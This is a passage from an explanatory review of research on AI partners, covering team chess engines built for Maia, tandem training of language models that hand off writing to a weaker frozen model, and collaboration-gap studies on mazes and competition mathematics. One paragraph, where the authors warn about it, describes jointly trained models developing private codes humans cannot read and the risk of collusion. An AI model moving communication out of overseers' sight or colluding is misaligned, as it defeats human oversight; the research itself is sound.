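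The full engine scored 66.5% against the Leela-led team, compared with 62.5% for tricking alone and 57.0% for helping alone. Tricking is probably easier because a trap only has to work on the next move, whereas help has to remain useful after the other side replies.

Rewarding an engine for winning as a team therefore trains two skills, only one of which is cooperation. The helping variant's 57.0% is a better guide than the headline 66.5% to what an engine can gain by helping its partner. This difference matters for anyone who applies the coin flip to tasks without an opponent, as the later studies of language models do.

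### What happens when the strong engine only names the piece

In the piece-naming format, a strong engine can directly improve its partner's move by ruling out bad options. To test this, the researchers recorded the move Maia would have played with a free choice and compared how many points that move and the actual move lost. The look-ahead engine reduced its partner's loss by 0.3 points per move, as expected of a program that minimises this loss. The fine-tuned engine made its partner's moves worse by 0.07 points, and the tree-search engine, which led the best team in this format, made them worse by 0.22 points.

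Turns fell into four kinds, which explain some of this. Sometimes both players would have made the same move. Sometimes they preferred different moves with the same type of piece, and Maia played its own. When the brain named a different type of piece from the one Maia preferred to move, Maia played either the brain's intended move or a third one that neither had preferred. The researchers call these last two cases correction and disagreement.

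| | Leela as brain | Tree search as brain |
|---|---|---|
| Same move anyway | 44% of turns | 60% |
| Same type of piece, different move | 15% | 10% |
| Correction | 20% | 16% |
| Disagreement | 21% | 14% |
| Average saving from a correction | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Average cost of a disagreement | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |

These figures imply that the tree-search engine saved its partner about 0.4 points per move (0.16 × 4.3 − 0.14 × 2.1) and that Leela saved its partner about 0.7, but the paper's overall figures are −0.22 and −0.01. The gap is similar for both engines, so the two calculations probably used different versions of Maia's free choice, such as its most probable move in one and a randomly drawn move in the other. It is therefore uncertain whether the tree-search engine made its partner's moves worse, but on both calculations its effect was worse than Leela's.

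Part of its advantage came instead from tricking the opposing team in another way, through its corrections. The opponents lost 4.8 points on the move after one of these, compared with 3.8 after one of Leela's. Its own team also reached positions that suited Maia better. Choosing freely, Maia would have lost 3.29 points per move there, compared with 3.75 in the Leela-led team's positions. The paper does not separate how much of that difference came from good steering and how much from being ahead more often.

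The tree-search engine agreed with Maia more often than Leela did. To test whether a good brain should interfere as little as possible, the researchers had Maia play alone against a team of Leela and Maia. Maia alone scored 40%, so Leela's guidance helps despite the disagreements it causes.

### Partners the engines were not built for

All the results so far come from engines that had an accurate model of Maia 1100 or had trained with it. To test whether the skill carries over to a different partner, the researchers built a second set of engines for Maia 1900, the strongest version, and then paired each set with the other set's partner. The weak player on the opposing team changed too. All scores are against Leela-led teams.

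| Team leader | Built for | Coin flip with Maia 1100 | Coin flip with Maia 1900 | Piece naming with Maia 1100 | Piece naming with Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Maia 1100 | 56.5% | 41.5% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Tree search | Maia 1900 | 51.0% | 50.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| Look-ahead | Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 45.5% |
| Look-ahead | Maia 1900 | 55.0% | 65.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
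| Fine-tuned | Maia 1100 | 55.0% | 51.5% | 56.0% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Maia 1900 | 52.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

(This table comes from the paper's appendix. The main results give 56.5% and 55.0% where it has 55.0% and 56.0% for the look-ahead and fine-tuned engines in the piece-naming format.)

Every engine built for the stronger Maia also beat Leela when paired with the weaker one, though sometimes only narrowly. When engines built for the weaker Maia were paired with the stronger one, three of the six combinations scored below 50%. The fine-tuned engine scored 37.5% with Maia 1900, making it a much worse partner than Leela, which makes no allowance for a partner.

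The researchers suggest that tricking explains the asymmetry. An engine built for Maia 1100 plays objectively bad moves because it expects the opposing Maia to answer them badly. When Maia 1900 answers them well, the engine is left with a worse position. An engine built for Maia 1900 takes fewer such risks. Against Maia 1100 it misses some chances to set a trap, but missing them does not worsen its position. If this is right, a designer who is unsure how good the partner will be should assume a better one, at least in a game with opponents to trick. The experiment cannot confirm the explanation because it changes both weak players at once, so it cannot separate a failure to help the partner from a failure to trick the opponent.

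The next test used models of individual people, each made by training Maia further on one Lichess player's games. For a player rated 1650, a look-ahead engine scored 57% when it used a general Maia 1900 model and 68% when it used the model of that player. Both figures have an error of 2 points, so modeling the individual clearly helped.

A designer will rarely have a model of the exact partner. The researchers therefore paired the look-ahead engine with models of 23 individual players rated between 1400 and 1900, but gave it only the general Maia closest to each player's rating. The median score was 53.3%. After 3,000 games with each model, the engine was significantly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23, and the other five differences were not statistically significant. An approximate model of the partner was enough for a small gain, but most of the 16.5-point advantage with an exact model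 was lost.

The engines failed completely when their partner was an old version of Stockfish, whose search the researchers had limited until it played about as well as Maia 1100. The weakened Stockfish makes errors because it cuts calculations short, whereas Maia's errors resemble those of human beginners. It also rarely chose the same moves as any of the other engines.

| Team leader | Built for | With Maia 1100 | With weakened Stockfish |
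|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 44.0% |
| Look-ahead | Weakened Stockfish | 43.5% | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned | Maia 1100 | 55.0% | 44.0% |
| Fine-tuned | Weakened Stockfish | 48.5% | 51.0% |

Every engine scored below 50% with the partner it was not built for. Compatibility in these games therefore depends on a partner's style as well as its skill. An engine that has adapted to one weak player has learned that player's particular mistakes, which are hard to predict from a rating.

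### Tests with human players

No human played in any of these experiments, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The models of individual players are closer to people than the weakened Stockfish is, but they are models of past moves and do not reproduce how a person gets tired, learns during a game or wonders what a partner intends.

Tests with people remain rare in this field. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated how well humans and AI systems work together. They also caution that a person who plays better with an AI system's help may still not outperform the AI system alone.

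*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tests the central idea most closely. An assistant makes one move for a human player, who then finishes the game alone. This is the two-move example with a partner who always takes over. One version of the assistant plays Stockfish's best move, while the other plays the move with the highest expected result given how people with the player's rating usually continue. To estimate the expected result, the researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an input.

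In simulations from random positions, players rated 800 won about 2 percentage points more after the human-aware move than after Stockfish's move, and players rated 2400 won about 0.3 points more. Detecting such small differences with real people would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected 100 positions in which their model predicted a gain of at least 20 points. Twenty players from local chess clubs played 600 games from these positions, starting each game after Stockfish's move, after the human-aware move or with no help.

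The human-aware move was significantly better than Stockfish's for players rated under 2000. At the lowest ratings, the difference was more than 35 points, well above the prediction. At the highest ratings, there was no difference, although the model had predicted at least 20 points. The experiment is good evidence that the best move for an expert can be wrong for an ordinary player. Because of how the researchers chose the positions, it does not show how often this happens in normal play.

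The method also does not distinguish between helping the weak player and tricking the opponent. The opponent in these games was a model of a human player with a similar rating, so a move could do well because it made the weak player's next decisions easier or because it made the opponent's harder.

Narayanan and colleagues also simulated assistants that step in several times during a game. Their human-aware assistant evaluates each move as though the person will play all the later ones, an assumption that becomes less accurate the more often the assistant intervenes. For players rated 2400, it beat Stockfish only when it made no more than about 5% of the moves. For players rated 800, it stayed ahead until it made about half of the moves, which is the strong engine's share in the coin-flip format.

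People have also played the piece-naming format with an engine. Maia Chess' *platform v0* offers it to the public as a game mode. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 21 club members each played a full game with Maia 1500 as their partner, against a computer opponent close to their own rating. On every turn, the members chose whether to name the piece or make the move. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, but rated their satisfaction with the partner at only 2.7 out of 6 and the team's cohesion at 2.4.

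Maia 1500 was not trained as a partner and was weaker than some of the participants, so these results don't show whether a compatible engine would do better. In the simulations, where Maia plays the hand, the named piece only narrows its list of moves, but the interviews show that human players also treated it as a hint. One wondered whether there was a deeper reason for moving that piece, and another said that being told which piece to move made them second-guess themselves. Two suspected the engine of playing badly on purpose. A brain that chooses pieces using only a record of how people move when they play alone could not predict these reactions.

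## Language models that take turns with a weaker model on school mathematics

In team chess, the strong engines gained much of their advantage by setting traps for their opponents. A mathematics problem has no opponent, so when two language models write one solution together, the strong one can raise the team's success only by writing text that either of them can continue correctly. Tandem training uses this setting. West and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025 and presented it at a computational linguistics conference the following March.

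### Solutions that survive a change of author

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A model that knows advanced techniques might start by defining a generating function, which packs an entire sequence into a single formula. This is a valid start, but a collaborator who doesn't know generating functions couldn't continue it. Far more people could work with a proof by induction, which starts from the case n = 1. A designer could ask for such proofs in the prompt or train the model on examples of them, but West and colleagues argue that either approach requires the designer to define in advance what is intelligible, which varies with the reader and the task.

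They define intelligibility only by results. A strong model's solution is intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker model can take over at random points, at least for a few steps, without making the solution fail. They call this property handoff robustness. It depends on the partner, so the same proof can be intelligible to one model and not to another.

A partner can also pass this test by ignoring a passage it cannot follow and working out the rest from the question. This is easier on a short school problem than on a long proof.

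### How two models write one solution

Both models see the question, each in its own prompt, and everything written so far. At each step, both propose a next token. The model in control adds its token to the solution unless that token would begin a new word. In that case, a fair coin flip decides which model takes control, and that model adds its token. On average, a model therefore keeps control for about two words at a time. The models cannot coordinate or predict when control will switch.

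For each question, the two models write two solutions, and the second uses the first one's coin flips with heads and tails swapped. A program checks the final number in each solution. The training algorithm discards the wrong solutions and makes the correct ones more probable under the strong model, while the partner stays frozen. In the main experiments, the algorithm raises the probability of every word in a correct solution, including the words the partner wrote.

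In an invented example, the question is how many pencils Ana has left after she buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives 10 pencils away. The strong model tends to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, so it writes `3*12 = <<3*12=36>>36`. A coin flip then selects the partner, which is unfamiliar with this notation. It misreads `36>>36` as 3636 and continues with `pencils, and 3636 - 10 = 3626`. Because the final answer is wrong, the rollout scores 0 and the algorithm discards it, even though the strong model's own calculation was correct.

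In the second rollout, the swapped coin flips give the first calculation to the partner, which writes a plain `3*12 = 36`. The strong model continues in the same style with `36 - 10 = 26`. This rollout scores 1, and the algorithm makes its text more likely. The procedure does not refer to brackets. If brackets lower the team's chance of success, plain solutions will make up a larger share of the correct ones, and the strong model will drift towards writing them.

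### Three kinds of mismatch

The experiments use GSM8K, a set of 8,792 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it at a time when even the largest language models did badly on such questions. Cobbe and colleagues added double brackets like those in the pencil example to the sample solutions so that a model could use a calculator. Whenever the model wrote a well-formed bracket, a program filled in the result after the equals sign. West and colleagues do not mention a calculator and treat the brackets as jargon, a habit that a model picks up from GSM8K and that a general-purpose model lacks.

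The long-term aim is a superhuman model that people can follow. West and colleagues use a stronger model in place of the superhuman one and a weaker model in place of people. All their models are versions of Llama-2-7b, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The stronger model, the specialist, had extra training on GSM8K solutions, uses the brackets and gets 39% of the test questions right. The weaker one is the ordinary chat model, which they prompt in one of five languages. It gets 24% right in English and 12% in Serbian.

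| Setting | Strong model | Frozen partner | What counts as jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill gap | Specialist, English | Chat model, English | Double brackets |
| Skill and language gap | Specialist, English | Chat model in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian | Double brackets and English |
| Language gap | Chat model in one language | Chat model in another | The strong model's starting language |

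In the language gap setting, "strong" refers only to the model that learns, because both agents are the same chat model and the partner sometimes has the language better suited to the task.

Every ten updates, the researchers saved the strong model and had it answer the 1,319 test questions alone. They measured the share of answers that contained any brackets and used a program to estimate the answers' language. Because answers often mixed languages, they ran the program on overlapping stretches of eight tokens and averaged the results.

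### The brackets go first, then English

In the skill gap setting, the specialist used the brackets in 99% of its answers before training and in none after 20 updates, about a fifth of the way through. By then its accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, still well above the partner's 24%.

The brackets disappeared just as quickly when the partner also worked in another language, but English took longer to disappear. The strong model switched completely to the partner's language within 50 updates for three of the four languages, and within 80 for Bulgarian. It stayed more accurate than its partner throughout.

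In the language gap setting, the strong model switched to English before adopting its partner's language. For example, a model that started in German and had a French partner answered in English around the tenth update, although neither model had been prompted to use English. The training rollouts suggest why. Early rollouts often mixed the two languages, which seemed to confuse the models until they fell back on English partway through. Solutions that ended in English were correct more often, so the strong model learned to write in English. But the frozen partner kept starting in its own language, and the strong model eventually switched to that language, typically by the twentieth update.

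In these pairs, a strong model that started out less accurate than its partner caught up, while one that started out more accurate tended to lose accuracy, though it never fell below its partner's level.

Because ordinary reinforcement learning can also change how a model writes, the researchers trained the specialist again with the same algorithm on solutions it had written alone. The brackets stayed in 99% of its answers at every checkpoint, so something about sharing the rollouts must have removed them.

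### Why accuracy kept falling

After the brackets disappeared, the specialist's accuracy fell a little further and settled at around 30%. West and colleagues suspect the training algorithm, which trains the model only on correct solutions. Models solve easy problems more often than hard ones, so easy problems are overrepresented in the training data. For example, if half the problems are easy and the team solves 60% of those and 10% of the hard ones, six of every seven training solutions come from easy problems. The test keeps the original mix, so a model that has adapted to easy problems does worse on the test.

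Their evidence is the solo control, where accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%. This is a good reason to attribute most of the drop to the algorithm. It is weaker evidence for the explanation about easy problems, which would need a breakdown of accuracy by difficulty. The specialist had also trained on the same questions before reinforcement learning began, so more training on its own answers to them may have helped little.

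The tandem-trained model scored about 9 points below the untrained specialist, but only about 4 below its solo-trained twin. With 1,319 questions, a 4-point gap is a little more than sampling error would usually produce.

In a supplementary experiment, the researchers changed the algorithm in two ways. Failed solutions now counted, with a negative weight c, so that training made them less probable. The partner's words counted for less than the strong model's own, by a factor j. The quantity that training pushes up, summed over rollouts, is then

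weight × (log-probability of the strong model's words + j × log-probability of the partner's words)

where the weight is 1 for a correct solution and c for a wrong one, and all the probabilities are those that the strong model assigns. The main experiments correspond to c = 0 and j = 1.

To choose the two numbers, they trained on 90% of the training questions and picked the values that gave the pair, still taking turns, the best results on the other 10%. They ignored the brackets at this stage because, in a real application, a designer usually doesn't know which of the strong model's habits trouble its partner, and so couldn't pick values that avoid them. For the skill gap, they chose c = −0.5 and j = 0.2.

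| Specialist, answering alone | Answers with brackets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99% | 39% |
| Tandem training, 20 updates | 0% | 33% |
| Tandem training, later | 0% | About 30% |
| Solo training, later | 99% | 34% |
| Tandem training with both changes | Gone | About 40% |

With a French partner, c = −0.3 and j = 0.35 kept accuracy above 30%, compared with 22% to 24% in the main experiment, and the strong model still stopped using both the brackets and English. The specialist's accuracy therefore did not depend on the brackets, and dropping them does not inevitably cause the loss seen in the main runs.

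How much the partner hurts performance under the improved algorithm is less clear, because no comparison model was trained alone while also learning from its failures. Such a model might have scored well above 40%. The two changes were also introduced together, so the final test scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Adaptation or imitation

In the main experiments, the strong model could have stopped using brackets by copying its partner. The partner wrote about half of every solution and never used brackets by default, and the strong model trained on the partner's words as well as its own. This explanation is simpler than the natural reading of the results, which is that the strong model dropped the brackets because they made its partner fail.

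Copying correct solutions could, on its own, remove a harmless habit from the strong model. Suppose the strong model opens a bracket after each equals sign with probability x, the partner never does, and brackets don't affect whether the answer is right. If a fair coin decides which model writes, brackets follow x/2 of the equals signs in the correct solutions, so a model that fitted those solutions perfectly would use brackets half as often as before. Five such rounds would reduce a rate of 99% to about 3%. Actual training moves in smaller steps but in the same direction, so the brackets would still vanish. If training gave the partner's words weight j, each round would multiply the rate by 1/(1 + j), so the rate would not change at j = 0.

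Maximizing the joint reward does not involve copying the partner either. Jiao and colleagues, whose group includes two of the original researchers, derive that only the strong model's own words should count in the calculation, because changing the strong model cannot change the probabilities from which the frozen partner draws its words. They call the extra training on the partner's words "junior-imitation" and remove it in their own work on competition mathematics, where the strong model still became a better partner. Imitation is therefore unnecessary for some kinds of compatibility, but this result does not settle the case of the brackets, because their strong model started as an exact copy of its partner and had no separate notation to lose.

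The best evidence against pure copying comes from the supplementary experiment, which gave the partner's words a fifth of their earlier weight and trained the strong model away from the words in failed solutions. If 40% of the rollouts were correct, the average pull towards the partner's words would be 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.02, compared with 0.4 in the main runs. The brackets still disappeared. Since the pull towards copying was so weak, it seems likely that the brackets lowered the team's success. Counting the brackets in a run with j = 0 would be a cleaner test, as would comparing how often the partner goes wrong just after a bracket and just after a plain sum.

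A strong model that only copied its partner would have had no reason to pass through English, a third language, so success must have played some part. But if English solutions were more successful, the partner's persistence at least partly explains the later move away from English.

Whatever the cause, the strong model acquired a fixed habit rather than learning to recognize when its partner needs help. When the researchers tested it alone, it still left out the brackets and answered in the partner's language. The main results measure that habit and the model's solo accuracy, but not handoff robustness, which is how the paper defines intelligibility. The pair's joint score appears only in the supplementary experiment, where the researchers use it to choose c and j.

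### Noise with a direction

West and colleagues compare tandem training to dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training. Because any unit may be missing, the network cannot come to depend on one particular pattern of activity. Tandem training replaces the whole strong model with a weaker one at random moments, so the strong model cannot come to depend on its own private way of reasoning. In both cases the interruptions stop after training, and the finished model works by itself.

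The comparison explains why random handoffs might favour simple, robust solutions, but dropout, unlike a partner, has no preferred style. The same specialist ended up writing French with a French partner and Bulgarian with a Bulgarian one, even though its own prompts were always in English. A model that replies in Bulgarian has become harder to follow for someone who asks a question in English, even though it has become more intelligible to its partner by the paper's definition.

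A frozen partner constrains the strong model because the partner can continue only the kind of text it learned to handle before training began. If both models learned, they could adapt to each other. The checker scores only the final number, so a code that only the two models could read would earn as much as plain English, and possibly more if it were shorter or less prone to error. West and colleagues warn of such private codes and recommend requiring human language, along with verifiers and audits. They also note that getting better at continuing each other's text could help AI systems collude.

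They also propose replacing the single partner with a pool of partners that vary in ability, style, language and tools. An algorithm would more often choose partners the strong model still fails with, and gradually drop those it has learned to work with well. If the strong model had to hand over to French and Bulgarian partners in turn, it could no longer succeed by settling on one partner's language.

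## Taking turns on competition mathematics, and what it costs

West and colleagues' main results do not show how well two language models work together. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Collaboration Gap*, using 32 language models and mazes that a model could solve alone or with another model.

### Half a map each

Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls and the route from start to goal takes seven to nine steps. Two models each receive a copy with about half of the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The models exchange messages and can take a step only when both agree. They get no set format, so they have to work out whether (1, 2) means row 1, column 2 or the reverse. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covers.

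Each model also attempted mazes alone with both half-maps, to separate difficulty with split information from difficulty with a partner. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. The table shows o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, two OpenAI models that can both solve these mazes alone.

| Model that starts | Model that follows | Score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
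| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Since both models must agree to every step, o3 could have vetoed its partner's bad moves, but the mixed pairs still did worse than two copies of o3. It also matters which model starts. When o3 starts, it fixes a coordinate system, states where the route begins and asks for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini starts, it does little of this, and o3 partly copies its style and plans only the next few moves. A single opening message from o3, which had seen only half of the map, considerably improved the results of two weak models. o3 helped less the longer the weak models had been talking before it joined.

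Newer models have the same difficulty. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, found that GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of their mazes alone with the full map, but almost none when two copies exchanged complete responses. The copies did better when they exchanged only probabilities for the next move, after a small program had corrected these for over- and underconfidence. But for this model, most of the improvement probably came simply from favoring down and right, because the correct move was one of those two 97% of the time. Replacing every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well.

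Pairs of coding agents also did badly on more than 650 software tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. Some tasks may not need a partner. In *capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which covers 260 configurations of agents, how well one agent did alone best predicted whether extra agents would help. Above a certain level of solo performance, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result.

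In June 2026, Jiao and colleagues trained a model for competition mathematics in the same partnership it was tested in, which none of these earlier experiments had done. They measured both the pair's success and the strong model's performance alone.

### Training against a frozen copy

As in West and colleagues' experiments, a fair coin flip determines which of the two models writes each new word. West and colleagues tried only a simple training algorithm, while Jiao and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, calls the most common choice for training reasoning models.

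For each problem, the pair writes eight solutions, and a checker scores each final answer 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the tokens of right solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

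For each solution, training pushes up this sum:

sum over the strong model's tokens of advantage × log-probability of the token

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, which the formula leaves out. The sum skips the partner's tokens, but they still affect the advantage. If the partner goes wrong after an obscure step, training makes every token the strong model wrote in that solution less probable, including the harmless ones. The algorithm does not identify which token caused the mistake. But over thousands of solutions, tokens that tend to lead the partner into mistakes appear more often in wrong solutions, while harmless tokens appear in both right and wrong ones.

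Both models start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The strong model learns while its partner stays frozen. Unlike West and colleagues' specialist, the strong model has nothing to adapt to at first, because a solution that two identical models write in turns is statistically the same as one that either writes alone. The partner makes a difference only once the strong model has changed.

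The aim is therefore to keep a model easy to follow while it improves. Jiao and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with rewards only for outcomes, which began to mix languages and became hard to read.

### Why control changes hands at words

If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the strong model could keep control by not ending its sentences. As it became better than its partner, it would get more reward for doing so. Training would therefore make full stops less probable until the strong model was writing nearly everything, which is ordinary solo training again. Switching at paragraph breaks would cause the same problem.

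Flipping the coin at every token would prevent this, but the models would then keep breaking up each other's words. It is hard to write fluent text without starting new words, so the word is the longest unit that the strong model can't easily stretch.

The software counts a token as a new word if it begins with a space, which about 53,000 of the 151,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary do. Mathematical notation can run on for a long time without a space, so a model could keep control through an entire derivation. To prevent this, the software also flips the coin after 32 tokens without a new word.

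### Alone and with handoffs

The researchers trained on about 40,000 problems from past competitions and tested on four other sets of 90 to 581 problems each, including recent exams from the AMC and AIME, two American school competitions. For comparison, they used GRPO to train a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solutions it wrote alone.

In the main handoff test, the models strictly alternate, switching at each blank line, which usually marks the end of a reasoning step. Switching after a step is closer to how people or programs would share work than switching after every word. The strong model's training has ended, so it can no longer learn to avoid blank lines.

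The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, the researchers generate n attempts, count the number c that are right, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. If two of eight attempts are right, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%, even though only 25% of the attempts succeed. A pass@4 of 55% therefore does not mean that 55% of the model's answers are right.

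| Average pass@4 over the four sets | Ordinary GRPO | Tandem training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| With handoffs to the frozen partner | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Handoff robustness (share of solo score kept) | 94.3% | 99.8% |

With tandem training, the solo score was 0.7 points lower, which is within the margin of error, and the team score was 2.3 points higher. The chess engines lost far more solo strength for their gains.

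The robustness percentage makes the difference look a little larger than it is, because a lower solo score raises it. If the tandem-trained model had matched the other model's solo score of 55.6%, its 54.7% with handoffs would have given a robustness of 98.4%. The ratio can also exceed 100%, as it did in a test with eight attempts instead of four on three of the four sets, where the tandem-trained model scored 55.2% alone and 55.8% with its partner.

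The standard errors in that comparison are more than two points, so the error bars of the two team scores overlap. The overlap matters less because both strong models attempted the same problems, and comparing them problem by problem removes the variation that comes from some problems being harder than others. In this paired comparison across the three sets, the team gain was 1.9 points for four attempts (p = 0.010) and 2.1 points for eight (p = 0.034). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would double them, raising the p-value for eight attempts to 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

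The tests also account only for chance in the choice of problems. They don't measure how much the gain would vary if someone retrained both models from scratch, and a two-point difference could change with retraining.

The researchers repeated the handoff test using a coin flip at each blank line instead of strict alternation. The tandem-trained model was still ahead on all four sets, by 1.6 points on average for eight attempts, about half the 3.1 points reported for strict alternation. Its largest lead was 3.3 points on the AIME problems, and its smallest was 0.4 on Minerva. The smaller average may be the better guide to real work, where handoffs are often irregular, though Jiao and colleagues regard strict alternation as the more demanding test.

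### How well the partner predicts the text

To measure legibility, Jiao and colleagues had the frozen partner read solutions that each strong model had written alone. Before each token, the partner assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so perfect prediction would score 0.

The partner's cross-entropy was 0.129 on solutions from the ordinarily trained model and 0.118 on those from the tandem-trained model, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 88% and 89% per token. The difference per token is small because most tokens in a mathematical solution are easy to predict.

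Most of the difference comes from the openings of steps that depend on earlier text. The researchers had another language model separate these steps, such as "So L=3 works," from those that make sense by themselves. For self-contained steps, the partner predicted the openings about equally well whichever model had written them. For dependent steps, its cross-entropy on the openings was about 0.07 lower after tandem training, so it gave the right tokens about 7% more probability. Sorting the steps by a simple rule based mainly on their first word gave nearly the same result, although the two methods agreed on only 73.5% of the steps.

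The tandem-trained model's cross-entropy on its own solutions was 0.088, compared with 0.064 for the model with ordinary training. This suggests that tandem training did not lower the reader's cross-entropy by making the text blander, since blander text should also have been easier for the model itself to predict. Ordinary training seems to have made the model's next-word predictions more confident in ways that the partner's were not.

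Two further measures compare the models' probabilities more directly. One of them, token overlap, adds up the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each word. If the strong model gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "then" 0.3, while the partner gives each 0.5, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Across three of the test sets, average overlap with the partner was 0.973 after tandem training and 0.960 after ordinary training. Disagreement was therefore about a third lower after tandem training, although both trained models agreed closely with the partner.

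The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the strong model's probability for a token and q is the partner's. It is zero when the two match, and about 0.08 in the example. Jiao and colleagues applied it to how often each model used each token overall, and found a divergence 37% lower after tandem training. The first version of their paper, which used only three test sets, gave a reduction of 14%, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

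The model with ordinary training also uses more of the headings and set phrases of a formatted report, while the tandem-trained model keeps more of the words that connect one step to the next, such as "That is" and "This gives".

All of these measure prediction. A reader can predict familiar phrases without following the argument, or follow the argument despite unexpected wording. The researchers did find that the partner's cross-entropy was lower on right solutions than on wrong ones to the same problem, but only by about 0.005. A readable solution may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns that people are tempted to treat readable reasoning as the process that produced the answer.

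### Why a KL penalty does something else

If the benefit came only from staying close to the partner, a KL penalty would be an easier way to get it. Developers often use this penalty to keep a model near its starting point. The model writes its solutions alone, and training penalizes it by β times the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the frozen copy. Jiao and colleagues trained a third model this way, with β = 0.001. The accuracies below are for eight attempts on three of the test sets.

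| Training | Alone | With handoffs | Partner's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.0% | 52.7% | 0.132 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 56.0% | 52.9% | 0.127 |
| Tandem | 55.2% | 55.8% | 0.122 |

The penalty took the model about halfway to the legibility of tandem training but hardly improved the pair's results. Stronger penalties made the text easier for the partner to predict but lowered both solo and team performance. At the strong setting, solo pass@4 on all four sets dropped to 50.2%, more than 5 points below ordinary training.

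A KL penalty can be the same for a harmless departure from the partner as for a harmful one. Suppose the partner gives a probability of 1% both to the word "whence" and to the name of a theorem that it cannot apply. If the strong model is equally likely to use either, both incur the same penalty. When the models write a solution together, the partner can carry on after "whence" but will probably go wrong after the theorem's name, so only the theorem lowers the reward. Training on this shared reward therefore leaves the strong model free to differ from its partner where doing so is harmless. It may even learn a useful new method, provided the partner can continue from it.

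Under a KL penalty, the strong model always continues its own writing, whereas in tandem training its partner has written about half of what it reads, including some mistakes. The strong model can therefore learn to continue unfamiliar reasoning and correct errors. Some of the team's gain may come from this skill rather than from clearer writing.

Both effects would raise the pair's score. One way to separate them would be to have the strong model start a solution and the partner finish it alone, as Lee and colleagues did in their work on truncated reasoning. The strong model then could not correct anything the partner wrote.

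### The price of two models

Both models must process every token in a tandem rollout, whichever of them wrote it, so that either can continue when control changes. Jiao and colleagues' first prototype was about four times slower than generating text with one model, and it filled the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor after 512 tokens, far too few for long mathematical solutions. They then built the turn-taking into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, with each model on its own processor. This reduced the slowdown to about a factor of two, as expected when two equally large models run in sequence. The extra time would increase with the partner's size.

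Total training time rose by much less. Tandem training took about 20% longer to reach its best checkpoint, needing 9.4 hours and 120 updates, compared with 7.8 hours and 200 updates for ordinary training. At the same speed, 200 tandem updates would have taken almost 16 hours. The extra updates probably wouldn't have helped, because the tandem-trained model's performance fell sharply when training went on for long enough. The researchers suggest that the strong model eventually moves so far from its frozen partner that joint solutions fail more often, but they haven't tested this explanation.

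The legibility results are harder to interpret because the tandem-trained model had received fewer updates than the model it was compared with, and so had less opportunity to move away from the partner. After the same number of updates, ordinary training produced slightly more legible text than tandem training, but a less capable model. Stopping ordinary training early therefore also keeps a model's text easy to predict, though tandem training lets the model improve further while losing little of that legibility.

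The choice of checkpoints may also account for some of tandem training's team gain in the handoff test. The researchers chose the tandem run's best checkpoint by how well the pair did, and the ordinary run's by how well the model did alone. Selecting both by team score would show how much of the gain comes from this difference, although it might change the comparison of solo performance.

### A small model and a very familiar partner

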